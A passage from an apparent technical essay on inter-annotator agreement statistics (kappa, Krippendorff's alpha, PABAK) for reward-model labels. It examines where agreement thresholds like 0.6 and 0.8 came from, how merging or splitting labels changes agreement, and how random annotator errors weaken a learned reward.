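Raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 are all higher for Cleo and Dan, whose labels would train a reward model to score every dangerous response as safe. The objection to the corrected coefficients is therefore serious for a safety axis, where the reward must capture the rare cases.

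Kappa ranks the two pairs correctly, but a threshold of 0.6 would reject both. Rejecting Ana and Ben would be a mistake, because the responses they both flag include 18 of the 20 violations and only two false alarms. If the developer dropped the axis, the reward would lose this information and might contain no penalty for dangerous advice. The developer still shouldn't train on Ana's flags alone, because only 28% of the responses she flags are violations.

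A second test could show whether a low kappa comes from poor annotators or a rare label. If the developer gave both pairs a sample in which half of the responses were known violations, Ana and Ben's kappa would be about 0.81, and Cleo and Dan's would be about 0. The test would also expose violations that both annotators miss, which no agreement statistic can detect in ordinary data. Ana and Ben's higher kappa would reflect their skill, but most of Ana's flags would still be wrong on ordinary responses, where violations are rare.

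### Which numbers to report

For a rare label, a developer should report raw agreement and kappa together with how often each annotator used each label, because no single coefficient is enough. The frequencies show whether a low kappa could come from a rare label. They can also reveal that annotators applied different standards, as with the expert who rejected 10% of labels and the one who rejected 0.5%.

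The developer should also report agreement on the rare label itself. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) gives the formula:

agreement on a label = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of items that both annotators mark, and b and c are the numbers that each annotator marks alone. In that paper's example, examiners reached 94% agreement on "yes" but only 22% on "no". For the experts who reviewed the records of AI scientists, agreement comes to about 96% on "correct" and 11% on "incorrect".

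Some researchers already report something close to this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, had sparse labels and reported an F1 score for each one, along with AC1 and a correlation coefficient. With two annotators, a label's F1 score equals the result of the agreement formula above. For schemes with more than two labels, *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) similarly recommends checking the kappa for each category, because the overall figure can hide a problem in one of them.

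Percentages for a rare label should also be reported with the underlying counts. At a prevalence of 2%, 300 responses would contain only about six violations, so a disagreement over one or two of them could greatly change the result.

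## Where the thresholds come from

The examples so far have used a threshold of 0.6. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) reports that journals typically expect kappa to reach this level. It cites a 1977 statistics paper as the source, but that paper doesn't recommend a minimum.

### Landis and Koch's labels

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, presented a general method for testing hypotheses about agreement. In their example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients. To keep their wording consistent, Landis and Koch gave names to ranges of kappa:

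| Name | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.8 |
| Substantial | Above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| Moderate | Above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| Fair | Above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| Slight | From 0 to 0.2 |
| Poor | Below 0 |

They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the neurologists' diagnoses. They gave no reason for a boundary at 0.6 rather than 0.55 and didn't say how much agreement a diagnosis requires. Their published counts give a kappa of 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients. Both values count as "fair", although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients in each city.

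Researchers have drawn different minimums from the same bands. In medical diagnosis, according to Artstein and Poesio, values above 0.4 generally count as adequate, including the whole "moderate" band that a threshold of 0.6 would exclude. Bland mentions the bands but says the standard for good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. Standards should also be expected to vary between fields, according to a handbook chapter from AgreeStat.

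### Krippendorff's limits for drawing conclusions

Two stricter limits, 0.67 and 0.8, come from content analysis, the systematic study of texts and broadcasts. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, ran into the problem of disagreement in the late 1960s, when he helped study television violence for the US Surgeon General. He recalled in *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (Krippendorff and Pooley, 2023) that there was often very little agreement about whether violence was present at all. The project's leader, George Gerbner, suspected that the industry made its programmes ambiguous to avoid blame. Krippendorff agreed, but thought researchers who wanted to study the ambiguity would still have to describe it reliably.

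Krippendorff set out the limits in a 1980 textbook. Agreement above 0.8 counted as good reliability, and agreement between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. One of his reasons was that researchers often can't find an association between two variables if agreement on both is below 0.7. A formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 shows how unreliable labels hide an association:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

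If both variables have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.30 shows up as 0.21, and a researcher needs about twice as many items to detect it. This is a good reason to want reliable data before drawing a conclusion, but it doesn't justify setting the threshold at 0.67 in particular, because the observed correlation weakens gradually as reliability falls.

Krippendorff originally described the lower limit as "highly tentative and cautious" (quoted in Artstein and Poesio). By 2004, he had abandoned it and regarded 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose, and he called even that "a pretty low standard".

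Krippendorff's limits also assume that coders work independently from the same written instructions and have qualifications common enough that others could replace them. He sets out these requirements in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to a software package. If coders discuss how to interpret the instructions or settle doubtful cases by consensus, their agreement will be deceptively high. A developer whose annotators resolve hard cases together could therefore report 0.8 without meeting Krippendorff's standard.

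### How the numbers became rules

Jean Carletta brought the limits into computational linguistics. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) reviewed dialogue research by four groups, who had measured agreement in four different ways, none of which corrected for chance. Carletta mainly wanted a common measure that would make results comparable. Carletta repeated Krippendorff's limits and his caveat that the acceptable level "depends entirely on what one intends to do with the coding", but added that dialogue might be inherently harder to label than, say, the subject of a newspaper article, and left open whether the field could reach such levels.

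Other researchers soon cited Carletta as the authority for these limits. An early example is Poesio and Vieira's *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, a study of phrases such as "the house", which gives the lower limit as 0.68. About a decade later, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, wrote that researchers used a whole dataset if its kappa was high enough and discarded all of it otherwise, and that the threshold had settled at around 0.67. But Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, says the same field has settled on 0.8, with somewhat lower values acceptable in some circumstances.

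Recent AI research often uses a threshold of 0.6. In their 2025 study of language models that judged answers to mental-health questions, Liu and colleagues call a kappa of at least 0.60 an industry standard for strong agreement, citing a 2012 article by Mary McHugh. They add in a footnote that many texts recommend 0.80. The choice made little difference to their conclusion, because the models' average kappa was 0.118. The guide to agentic AI similarly treats values above 0.6 as generally acceptable. By contrast, *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) uses Landis and Koch's bands for their original purpose, to describe the strength of agreement, in this case between a model and expert reviewers of child welfare records.

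### Preference labels fall short of 0.6

Preference labels usually fall below a kappa threshold of 0.6. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 76% for summaries and 73% for responses to general instructions. If the two responses in each pair appear in random order, annotators should choose the first about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, so kappa is about 0.52 for the summaries and 0.46 for the general instructions.

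These datasets are not unusually poor. Wong and colleagues put the typical range for evaluations of user satisfaction or preference at 0.3 to 0.5.

The 73% agreement figure comes from InstructGPT. Evaluators still preferred its responses to GPT-3's. InstructGPT's reward model learned only from preference rankings, so requiring a kappa of at least 0.6 would have left OpenAI without a learned reward.

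This could mean that 0.6 is too strict for training. Krippendorff wanted to protect conclusions that researchers draw directly from coded texts, whereas a reward model learns from thousands of labels and can average out some of their errors. Shen and colleagues tested this by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs, using four preference datasets and four models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels swapped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. Even if the original labels had been perfect, two annotators who each made random errors at that rate would have had a kappa of only (1 − 2 × 0.3)² = 0.16.

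The result is less reassuring than it looks, because a reward model that guesses at random is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 90% of that would mean 63%, a loss of 7 of the 20 points above chance. The swapped labels also moved the predicted probabilities towards 50%, so the model distinguished less sharply between good and bad responses. The errors were random, and simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta suggest that patterned disagreement is harder for a model to overcome.

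Artstein and Poesio raise a more basic objection to judging labels by whether a model can learn from them, because a model might generalise well from labels that don't correspond to anything real. They see annotator agreement as a minimum requirement for believing that the labels capture something observable.

Cleaner labels could plausibly have made InstructGPT better, as a defender of the gate could also argue. Its win over GPT-3 doesn't rule this out, because that would require a comparison with a similar model trained on cleaner preferences. But this is a reason to improve the labels, whereas a gate removes the axis. To justify removing it, a developer would have to show that the model does better without it, and the evidence from InstructGPT suggests that the model did better with it.

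Agreement also depends on how difficult the pairs are. Shen and colleagues note an earlier finding that annotators agree less when two responses are similar in quality. A kappa of 0.46 could therefore mean that annotators were careless throughout, or that they agreed on clear cases and disagreed on close ones. Disagreement on close pairs may do little harm, since it trains the reward model to give similar scores to responses of similar quality.

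A developer could also raise kappa just by choosing pairs with more obvious differences, but this might not improve the reward. Shen and colleagues compared training on pairs with less similar responses, as measured by a text-similarity score, with training on a random sample of the same size. The less similar pairs often helped their smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

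Easy items can also hide poor agreement on harder ones. Artstein describes four annotators who rated the coherence of a virtual character's replies from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 overall, well above 0.6, and 0.794 for replies that addressed the user's question. For replies that evaded the question, which made up about half of the data, it was 0.097. The annotators could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent, but they couldn't reliably rank them against each other. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to prefer direct answers, but it would get almost no guidance on choosing between two evasive ones.

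### Estimating the noise behind a kappa

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman use the distinction between easy and hard items to estimate noise. In their model, annotators always agree on easy items and label hard ones at random. Let s be the share of easy items and q the probability that two annotators match on a hard one.

1. Annotators match on every easy item and on a share q of the hard ones, so Po = s + (1 − s)q.
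2. If each label is as common among easy items as among hard ones, chance agreement is also q.
3. Kappa is therefore (s + (1 − s)q − q) / (1 − q), which simplifies to s.

Kappa is then the share of easy items. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items with two equally common labels and match on 900, which gives a kappa of 0.8. About 800 items are easy, and the other 100 matches are due to chance. If a developer kept only the matching labels, about 11% of them would be random guesses. Allowing for sampling error, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman give an upper limit of 13.8%, with 95% confidence. For Poesio and Vieira's definite descriptions, where two annotators disagreed on 121 of 992 items, the limit is 15%.

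In the earlier error model for Ana and Ben, where errors were equally likely on every item, a kappa of 0.8 meant that only 0.3% of matching labels were wrong. If errors occur only on hard items, and half of the lucky matches happen to be right, about 5.6% of matching labels are wrong at the same kappa. A developer therefore can't tell from kappa alone how many matching labels are wrong.

More annotators can make a low kappa acceptable. In a second example, five annotators label 1,000 items and all five agree on 660. Kappa is probably about 0.64, so a researcher with a threshold of 0.67 would discard the data. But five annotators who each tossed a coin would all agree only once in 16 times. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of the unanimous labels are due to chance, which is a smaller share than among the matching labels from the pair with a kappa of 0.8.

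The same reasoning applies to preference pairs with a kappa of 0.46:

| Annotators who must all agree | Pairs kept | Kept pairs decided by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 37% |
| 3 | 60% | 23% |
| 5 | 49% | 7% |

A developer could choose a tolerable level of noise and pay for enough annotators to reach it, instead of rejecting the axis. However, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend unanimous labels mainly for test data, where noise can make one algorithm look better than another by chance. A reward model trained only on unanimous pairs would have few close calls in its training data and might exaggerate small differences.

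The model is also a simplification, as its creators acknowledge, because items may have more than two levels of difficulty. Their work on metaphor gives the model some support. Annotators who returned to their labels after four to eight weeks withdrew some of them, which suggests that they had been close to guessing on those items.

### Comparing annotators with a second group

Wong and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold can't show whether a low kappa comes from the annotators, the instructions or the task itself. They propose having a second group label the same items instead. They tested this on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur using the same videos and labelling forms.

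To compare two groups, they pair each annotator's label with labels for the same item from the other group and calculate a cross-kappa:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between the groups) / (disagreement expected by chance)

This will be low if annotators within each group disagree, even when the groups are otherwise alike. The researchers therefore divide it by the geometric mean of the two groups' own kappas:

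normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa of group 1 × kappa of group 2)

A result near 1 means that annotators agree with the other group about as well as with their own.

| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
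| Contemplation | Budapest, Kuala Lumpur | 0.12, 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

A kappa threshold of 0.6 would reject the sadness labels from both Mexico City and Budapest, although the two cities largely agreed with each other. It would accept the labels for contentment and contemplation from Kuala Lumpur, which were almost unrelated to those from the other cities. The annotators in Kuala Lumpur may have shared a different but valid interpretation of these words, much as the experts and crowdworkers who rated news summaries may have been judging different qualities. A developer who wants a reward to reflect more than one population needs to know about such differences, which a kappa from a single city can't show.

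A good match between groups isn't enough either, as the labels for awe show. The normalised figure of 0.69 suggests that the average ratings in Mexico City and Budapest were fairly similar, but a single label with a kappa of 0.12 is mostly noise. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of an average, implies that a developer would need about 11 labels per video to reach a reliability of 0.6. For preference pairs with a kappa of 0.46, the average of two labels would reach 0.63. Whether an axis passes a threshold can therefore depend on how many labels the developer buys for each item.

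For a new dataset, Wong and colleagues suggest asking trusted annotators, such as medical experts or the researchers themselves, to relabel a random sample, with at least two labels per item. If the original annotators agree much less than the trusted ones, the instructions may be vague or the annotators underqualified, though they may also just be more diverse. If the original annotators agree much more, they may have colluded, or the instructions may have oversimplified the task. A fixed minimum would miss collusion and oversimplification because it only rules out low agreement.

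Comparing the original annotators with trusted annotators gives a more realistic target for a difficult axis. If trusted annotators reach a kappa of only 0.4 with each other, a threshold of 0.6 would require more agreement from the original annotators than the trusted ones can achieve. A developer would still have to decide how close to 1 the normalised figure should be, and both groups could make the same mistake.

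## Why agreement usually falls as labels become finer

Developers who want a reward to capture more detail can give annotators more labels to choose from. Annotators then tend to agree less, although the arithmetic of kappa suggests the opposite. Suppose Ana and Ben each label 80% of responses correctly, all labels are equally common, and errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. The earlier formula for K labels, κ = (1 − eK / (K − 1))², then gives a higher kappa for every label added:

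| Number of labels | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 65% | 20% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 64% | 10% | 0.60 |

Two annotators who are both wrong about an item always match if there are only two labels, but with ten labels they match only one time in nine, assuming they pick among the wrong labels at random. A match is therefore better evidence that both are right when there are ten labels.

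In practice, annotators become less accurate as the choice gets harder. With ten labels, their accuracy could drop from 80% to 64% before kappa fell back to 0.36. If kappa falls when a developer adds labels, accuracy has probably fallen a lot.

### Confusing a label with its neighbour

Accuracy falls because fine labels differ only slightly. Suppose Ana and Ben label the main fault in each response as a false claim, an unsupported claim, a rude tone or a preachy tone, and all four faults are equally common. They seldom mistake a factual fault for a fault of tone, but they often confuse false claims with unsupported ones, and rudeness with preachiness. Each annotator chooses the right label 70% of the time, the other label in the same pair 25% of the time, and each label in the other pair 2.5% of the time.

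1. Both choose the right label with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both choose its neighbour with probability 0.25² = 0.0625. They also choose the same label from the wrong pair about 0.1% of the time. So Po = 0.554.
2. Each annotator uses every label a quarter of the time, so Pe = 0.25 and kappa is 0.304 / 0.75 = 0.41.
3. If the developer merges each pair, the annotators are right 95% of the time. Po rises to 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, Pe to 0.5 and kappa to 0.81.
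4. On the 90.5% of responses where they chose the same pair, they also chose the same label 0.554 / 0.905 = 61.2% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so kappa for the choice within a pair is 0.22.

The four-label axis would fail a threshold of 0.6, even though Ana and Ben can reliably tell factual faults from faults of tone. Merging the labels would keep that information.

The effect of merging the false and unsupported labels depends on the reward. If the reward deducts the same amount for both kinds of claim, merging the labels changes nothing. If it deducts more for false claims, the extra penalty depends on labels with a kappa of 0.22. Even those labels contain some information, because an annotator who picks the correct pair of labels chooses the right one of the two about 74% of the time. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of six such labels would have a reliability of about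 0.63.

A high overall kappa can hide a distinction that annotators can't make. Suppose a scheme has ten equally common labels. Ana and Ben apply eight of them perfectly, but each tosses a coin to choose between the other two. They match on 90% of responses and chance agreement is 10%, so kappa is 0.89. The scheme passes the strict threshold of 0.8, although kappa between the two labels they guess between is zero.

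It therefore makes sense to test what each added distinction contributes. A developer can calculate kappa on the merged labels, then again for the finer choice on the items where annotators agreed about the broad one. The second test needs no extra labelling, but its sample is smaller. If Ana and Ben labelled 300 responses, they would choose the same pair on about 272, or 136 for each pair. A kappa of 0.22 on 136 responses has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.39.

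### Where three lexicographers disagreed

Dictionary senses are an example of fine labels that people can merge into broader ones. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked three professional lexicographers to work independently on 363 items, choosing a word's sense in context from those listed in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The researchers then merged WordNet's senses into broader concepts and scored the same answers again.

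| | WordNet senses | Merged senses |
|---|---|---|
| All three lexicographers agree | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.537 | 0.740 |

Both columns use the same answers from the lexicographers. Merging the labels produced unanimous agreement on 42.7% of the items on which they had disagreed.

Some of the disagreements would probably have remained however much training the lexicographers had. In a sentence about a court ruling that found "no evidence the jury was driven by passion", two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and one chose the legal sense. Each side gave a sensible reason. For a quotation followed by "says", one lexicographer pointed out that it might have come from a written statement. The text didn't show whether anyone had spoken aloud, so annotators couldn't determine this from the text.

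The lexicographers agreed on other fine distinctions. In a phrase about bells "calling the faithful to evensong", all three chose the sense of commanding someone to come rather than the sense of calling a meeting. One explained that the first sense takes people as its object and the second takes a meeting. A developer who merged senses wholesale could lose distinctions like this one, which experts draw consistently.

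The 363 items were unusually hard. Philippov and colleagues started with 4,917 and used language models to find those whose existing labels looked wrong, so the kappa of 0.537 doesn't measure agreement on ordinary sentences. The lexicographers' screen also highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had marked as plausible. The lexicographers were warned that a highlight was not a hint, but the highlights could still have drawn them towards the same answers.

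The researchers also found that relabelling the SemCor corpus improved the word-sense models trained on it. New labels can correct mistakes, but where experts have good reasons to disagree, relabelling won't settle the question.

### Ruling out an automatic rise

Merging labels can turn a mismatch into a match but never the reverse, so raw agreement can't fall, whichever labels a researcher merges. To find out how much of the improvement was automatic, Philippov and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random mergers. Each time, they sorted each word's senses into random groups, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same as in the real merger.

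The 1,000 random mergers raised kappa by 0.093 on average, while the real one raised it by 0.203, more than any of the random ones. Merging senses at random would therefore have produced a little under half of the improvement. The rest came from merging the senses that the lexicographers confused. Without this control, a researcher could merge unrelated labels, see agreement rise, and conclude that the old labels had been too fine.

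Random merging raised kappa even though kappa is supposed to correct for chance. In the example of the four faults, random merging would leave kappa unchanged on average. There are three ways to divide four labels into two pairs. Merging the labels that annotators confuse gives a kappa of 0.81, and each of the other two ways gives 0.20. The average is 0.41, the same as the kappa for four labels. Raw agreement, however, would rise from 55% to an average of 70%.

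The lexicographers' kappa behaved more like raw agreement because of how the researchers calculated chance. They treated every sense of every word as a label in one large scheme, which put chance agreement below 2%. But a lexicographer labelling "evidence" can choose only among the senses of "evidence". When the researchers based chance on the number of senses available for each item, merging senses raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.60. That gain of 0.17 is still large, but the merged senses only just reach a threshold of 0.6, whereas the first calculation had put them well above it, at 0.740.

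Which labels were merged also mattered more than how many remained. Philippov and colleagues compared their own set of broad senses with three made by other researchers. Two of the three had fewer groups per word than theirs, yet all three resolved a smaller share of the disagreements, between 26% and 38%. Their set came from their own company, though they had developed it before the study. It also matched the divisions in five professional dictionaries more closely than the others did.

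### Ten, a hundred and a thousand topics

Merging labels helps less when annotators already disagree about the broad categories. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) hired 12 annotators to label the topics of English texts with the Dewey Decimal system, which divides 10 broad topics into 100 narrower ones and those into 1,000. Three annotators labelled each item, which was either a single sentence or a passage of five sentences.

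| Number of topics | Fleiss' kappa, sentences | Fleiss' kappa, passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Kappa fell at each step, although the last row comes from a smaller set of 904 sentences and 172 passages that the annotators labelled in their remaining time.

Although kappa fell from 0.52 to 0.38, a rough calculation suggests that annotators disagreed more about the broad topic than about the narrow topic within it. If topics were equally common, these kappas would mean that two annotators chose the same broad topic for about 57% of passages and the same narrow topic for about 39%. Once they agreed on the broad topic, they also agreed on the narrow one about two thirds of the time, far more than the one time in ten expected by chance. The two-thirds figure probably overstates slightly how well they could tell narrow topics apart, because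 annotators could leave the narrow topic blank if none fitted, and two blanks counted as a match.

Most of the disagreement therefore arose at the broad level. Returning to ten topics would raise kappa only to 0.52, still below 0.6. In particular, annotators often confused literature with other broad topics such as history or the arts. Clarifying the boundaries between those topics would probably help more than removing the finer topics.

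A label that means "none of these" can also raise agreement. With 100 topics, annotators in the study agreed less on passages than on single sentences, although a passage gives them more to go on. Barrett and colleagues explain that kappa was higher for sentences partly because many short ones, such as "Ok", have no topic, and annotators often agreed on that. In five-sentence passages, they more often chose an actual topic and had more ways to differ. A reward axis could look reliable for the same reason if most responses fall under "not applicable", so a developer should also check agreement on the remaining responses.

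### Merging labels until annotators agree

OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text, grouped WordNet's word senses because annotators had struggled to tell them apart. According to *Detecting and Extracting Events from Text Documents* (2016), the project arranged the senses of each word in a tree, with broad distinctions at the root and WordNet's own senses at the leaves. Annotators saw the groups with grammatical and semantic criteria for choosing between them, and reached up to 90% raw agreement. The criteria may partly explain this agreement, since annotators had rules to apply as well as fewer labels to choose from.

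A developer can merge labels and test again until agreement is high enough. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) automated this process for labels that describe how AI agents fail. Four language models label records of five agent runs and discuss their differences. If their average kappa is below 0.75, the system merges overlapping labels, adds missing ones or redefines unclear ones, and the models label five more runs. The system allows up to five rounds.

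A developer who revises and retests a labeling scheme until it passes gives it several chances to pass by luck. If an unreliable scheme had a one-in-five chance of passing each round, it would have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least one of five rounds. Discussion between annotators raises agreement further, which is why Krippendorff required coders to work independently. Before using the final scheme, the developer should test it on new items with annotators who haven't discussed them.

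The loop by Cemri and colleagues also measures agreement on broad areas of failure, so passing it doesn't show that annotators can distinguish the individual labels. The researchers compared the models' majority labels with those of human experts on 117 agent runs. Kappa was 0.725 for three broad areas but about 0.34 for 20 fine categories. After discussion, pairs of models agreed with each other on the fine categories at 0.59 to 0.79, so they had reached a shared reading of the categories that differed from the experts'.

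Merging labels can also leave agreement almost unchanged. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label the purpose of code edits, such as debugging or exploration, and a human check of 100 labels agreed with the model on 81%. Merging the six purposes into three raised agreement only to 83%, so nearly all the disagreements were between purposes in different groups. Even that small gain is doubtful, because three labels produce more chance matches than six.

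A developer can't decide when to stop merging labels from agreement alone, because a scheme with a single label would produce perfect raw agreement and no information about any response. The developer also needs to know which distinctions the reward will use, and to keep those even if they are harder to label.

### Two grades or three

Grades on a scale are a common kind of fine label, and researchers often merge them. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, had experts and language models mark 2,593 rubric criteria for long research reports as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" raised agreement between the experts and the models from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76. The researchers concluded that partial credit had added ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad ones.

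Much of that gain is automatic. The researchers measured agreement with macro F1, which averages the per-label agreement described earlier. Suppose a judge ignores the reports and guesses, using each label as often as the experts do. For a label with frequency p, the judge and the experts both choose it on a fraction p² of the criteria, so agreement on that label is 2p² / (2p) = p. The frequencies add up to 1, so the average is 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. Merging the labels would therefore raise this judge's score by 17 points, and it raised the real judges' scores by about 18.

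The improvement is smaller when the scores are rescaled in the same way as kappa, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The average score is then 0.46 for two grades and 0.32 for three. The models and experts probably did find "partially satisfied" hard to apply consistently. Merging it into "satisfied" instead would help to identify the cause. If agreement rose just as much, the middle grade itself would be the likely cause, whereas a smaller rise would suggest that judges mainly confused partial success with failure.

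These figures compare experts with models, so they don't show whether two experts would agree more with fewer grades. They also depend heavily on the wording of the criteria. Adding short examples to the criteria raised macro F1 by about one to four points. Letting a language model expand the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points, about as much as moving from two grades to three.

Removing the middle grade also removes the reward for partial success, a loss that an agreement statistic doesn't measure. A response that partly meets a criterion gets half the credit with three grades but none with two. If early attempts at a difficult task seldom fully succeed, the two-grade reward may give a model little to learn from, even though annotators apply it more consistently.

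Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. Their results might seem to support using fewer grades.

| Scale | Average student and average model | One student, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.65 |
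| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.57 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.63 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, which had the highest agreement overall and on four of the six sets of tasks. But the 0–100 scale came close to first, and it should have done worst if agreement simply fell as the number of grades rose. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so someone who wanted to give 74 out of 100 could give 3.7 out of 5. The study therefore varied the range of the numbers but let raters make equally fine distinctions on every scale.

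The left-hand column compares averages of 12 students and six models, and averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals. An agreement gate concerns individual annotators, so the right-hand column estimates their reliability by applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to the students' results. Both columns rank the scales in the same order, but even the highest estimate for an individual is well below the 0.957 that the researchers report for the average of all 12 students. A developer who buys one label per response should plan for a reliability of 0.65.

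### Splitting a judgement into parts

A developer can make labels finer by adding more grades to the same question, or by splitting one judgement into several smaller ones, such as by asking about each sentence instead of the whole response. When the judgement is split, annotators answer different questions, and their agreement can rise or fall.

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CQA-EVAL* with six physicians and 300 answers to patients' questions. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and human doctors each wrote a third of the answers. Three physicians judged each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes by grading up to six of its sentences. They used five grades, which the researchers merged into three or two before measuring agreement. The sentence column has two results because the researchers scored the sentences in two ways, one of which combined them into a verdict on the whole answer.

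| | Kappa, whole answer | Kappa, sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that physicians can check a factual claim on its own, but need the rest of the answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant. In an answer to the question about cooking beans in the mountains, "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is correct whatever surrounds it, but it is relevant only if the answer goes on to say that water boils at a lower temperature higher up. An annotator who sees the sentence highlighted could reasonably call it background, a digression or the first step of the explanation.

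The gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks. The researchers used Randolph's kappa, which extends PABAK to any number of labels and, like PABAK, can't show whether annotators agree on a rare label. Nearly all the sentences were correct, so agreement on the few incorrect ones would be more informative.

Splitting answers into sentences also changed how they ranked. When physicians judged whole answers, those by human doctors scored 0.78 for correctness, behind GPT-4 at 0.92 and Llama at 0.93. Judged sentence by sentence, the doctors' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The doctors had written shorter answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians mistook length for correctness. If so, a reward trained on the whole-answer labels could teach a model to write more, and one trained on the sentence labels would be less likely to. Splitting would then have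 made the labels more valid as well as more consistent.

A developer who adds grades can merge them again later without new annotation. Sentence labels are harder to convert into a judgement of the whole answer, and the result depends on the rule for combining them. Bologna and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if it contained a single incorrect sentence. Under that rule, if an annotator wrongly rejects 2% of correct sentences, 11% of entirely correct six-sentence answers will be counted as incorrect. An average over sentences would be less sensitive to these errors, but it would also let five harmless sentences outweigh one dangerous one.

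Labelling six sentences took the physicians 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for a single overall judgement. Labelling three sentences took about as long as judging the whole answer and was nearly as informative as labelling six, with a rank correlation above 0.8 between the resulting scores.

Neither method produced good agreement about risks. To judge whether an answer communicates risks properly, physicians have to think of what it should have included, and they can't highlight a sentence that isn't there. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a checklist of risks might help. For an answer about ibuprofen, annotators could then check whether it mentions stomach bleeding, instead of each deciding which warnings a patient needs.

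## What disagreement does to a learned reward

According to the fourth premise of the argument for a gate, training on an axis does more harm than leaving it out once kappa falls below some value. Whether this happens depends on the kind of disagreement. Random errors weaken the preference a reward model learns, whereas systematic errors can teach it a different one.

### Random errors and the square root of kappa

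Suppose again that half of the responses are correct and that each annotator mislabels a response with probability e. Annotators mark a correct response as correct with probability 1 − e, and an incorrect one as correct with probability e. If a reward simply copied the labels, correct responses would earn more on average by:

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With perfect labels, this gap would be 1. Under these assumptions, kappa is (1 − 2e)², so the gap equals the square root of kappa. At a kappa of 0.25, each annotator mislabels a quarter of the responses and the gap is 0.5. Correct responses still earn a higher reward on average, as they do at any error rate below 50%.

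Random annotator errors mean that a developer needs roughly 1/κ times as many labels as they would without those errors. The errors multiply the correlation between the label and any feature of a response by √κ, and the number of labels a learner needs grows with the inverse square of that correlation.

| Kappa | Errors per annotator | Average gap in reward | Labels needed, compared with perfect ones |
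|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 0.89 | 1.25 times |
| 0.6 | 11% | 0.77 | 1.7 times |
| 0.4 | 18% | 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 34% | 0.32 | 10 times |

The labels do not become harmful at any point in the table. If errors are random, a low kappa is mainly a guide to how many labels the developer needs to buy. At a kappa of 0.1, improving the instructions would probably cost less than buying ten times as many labels.

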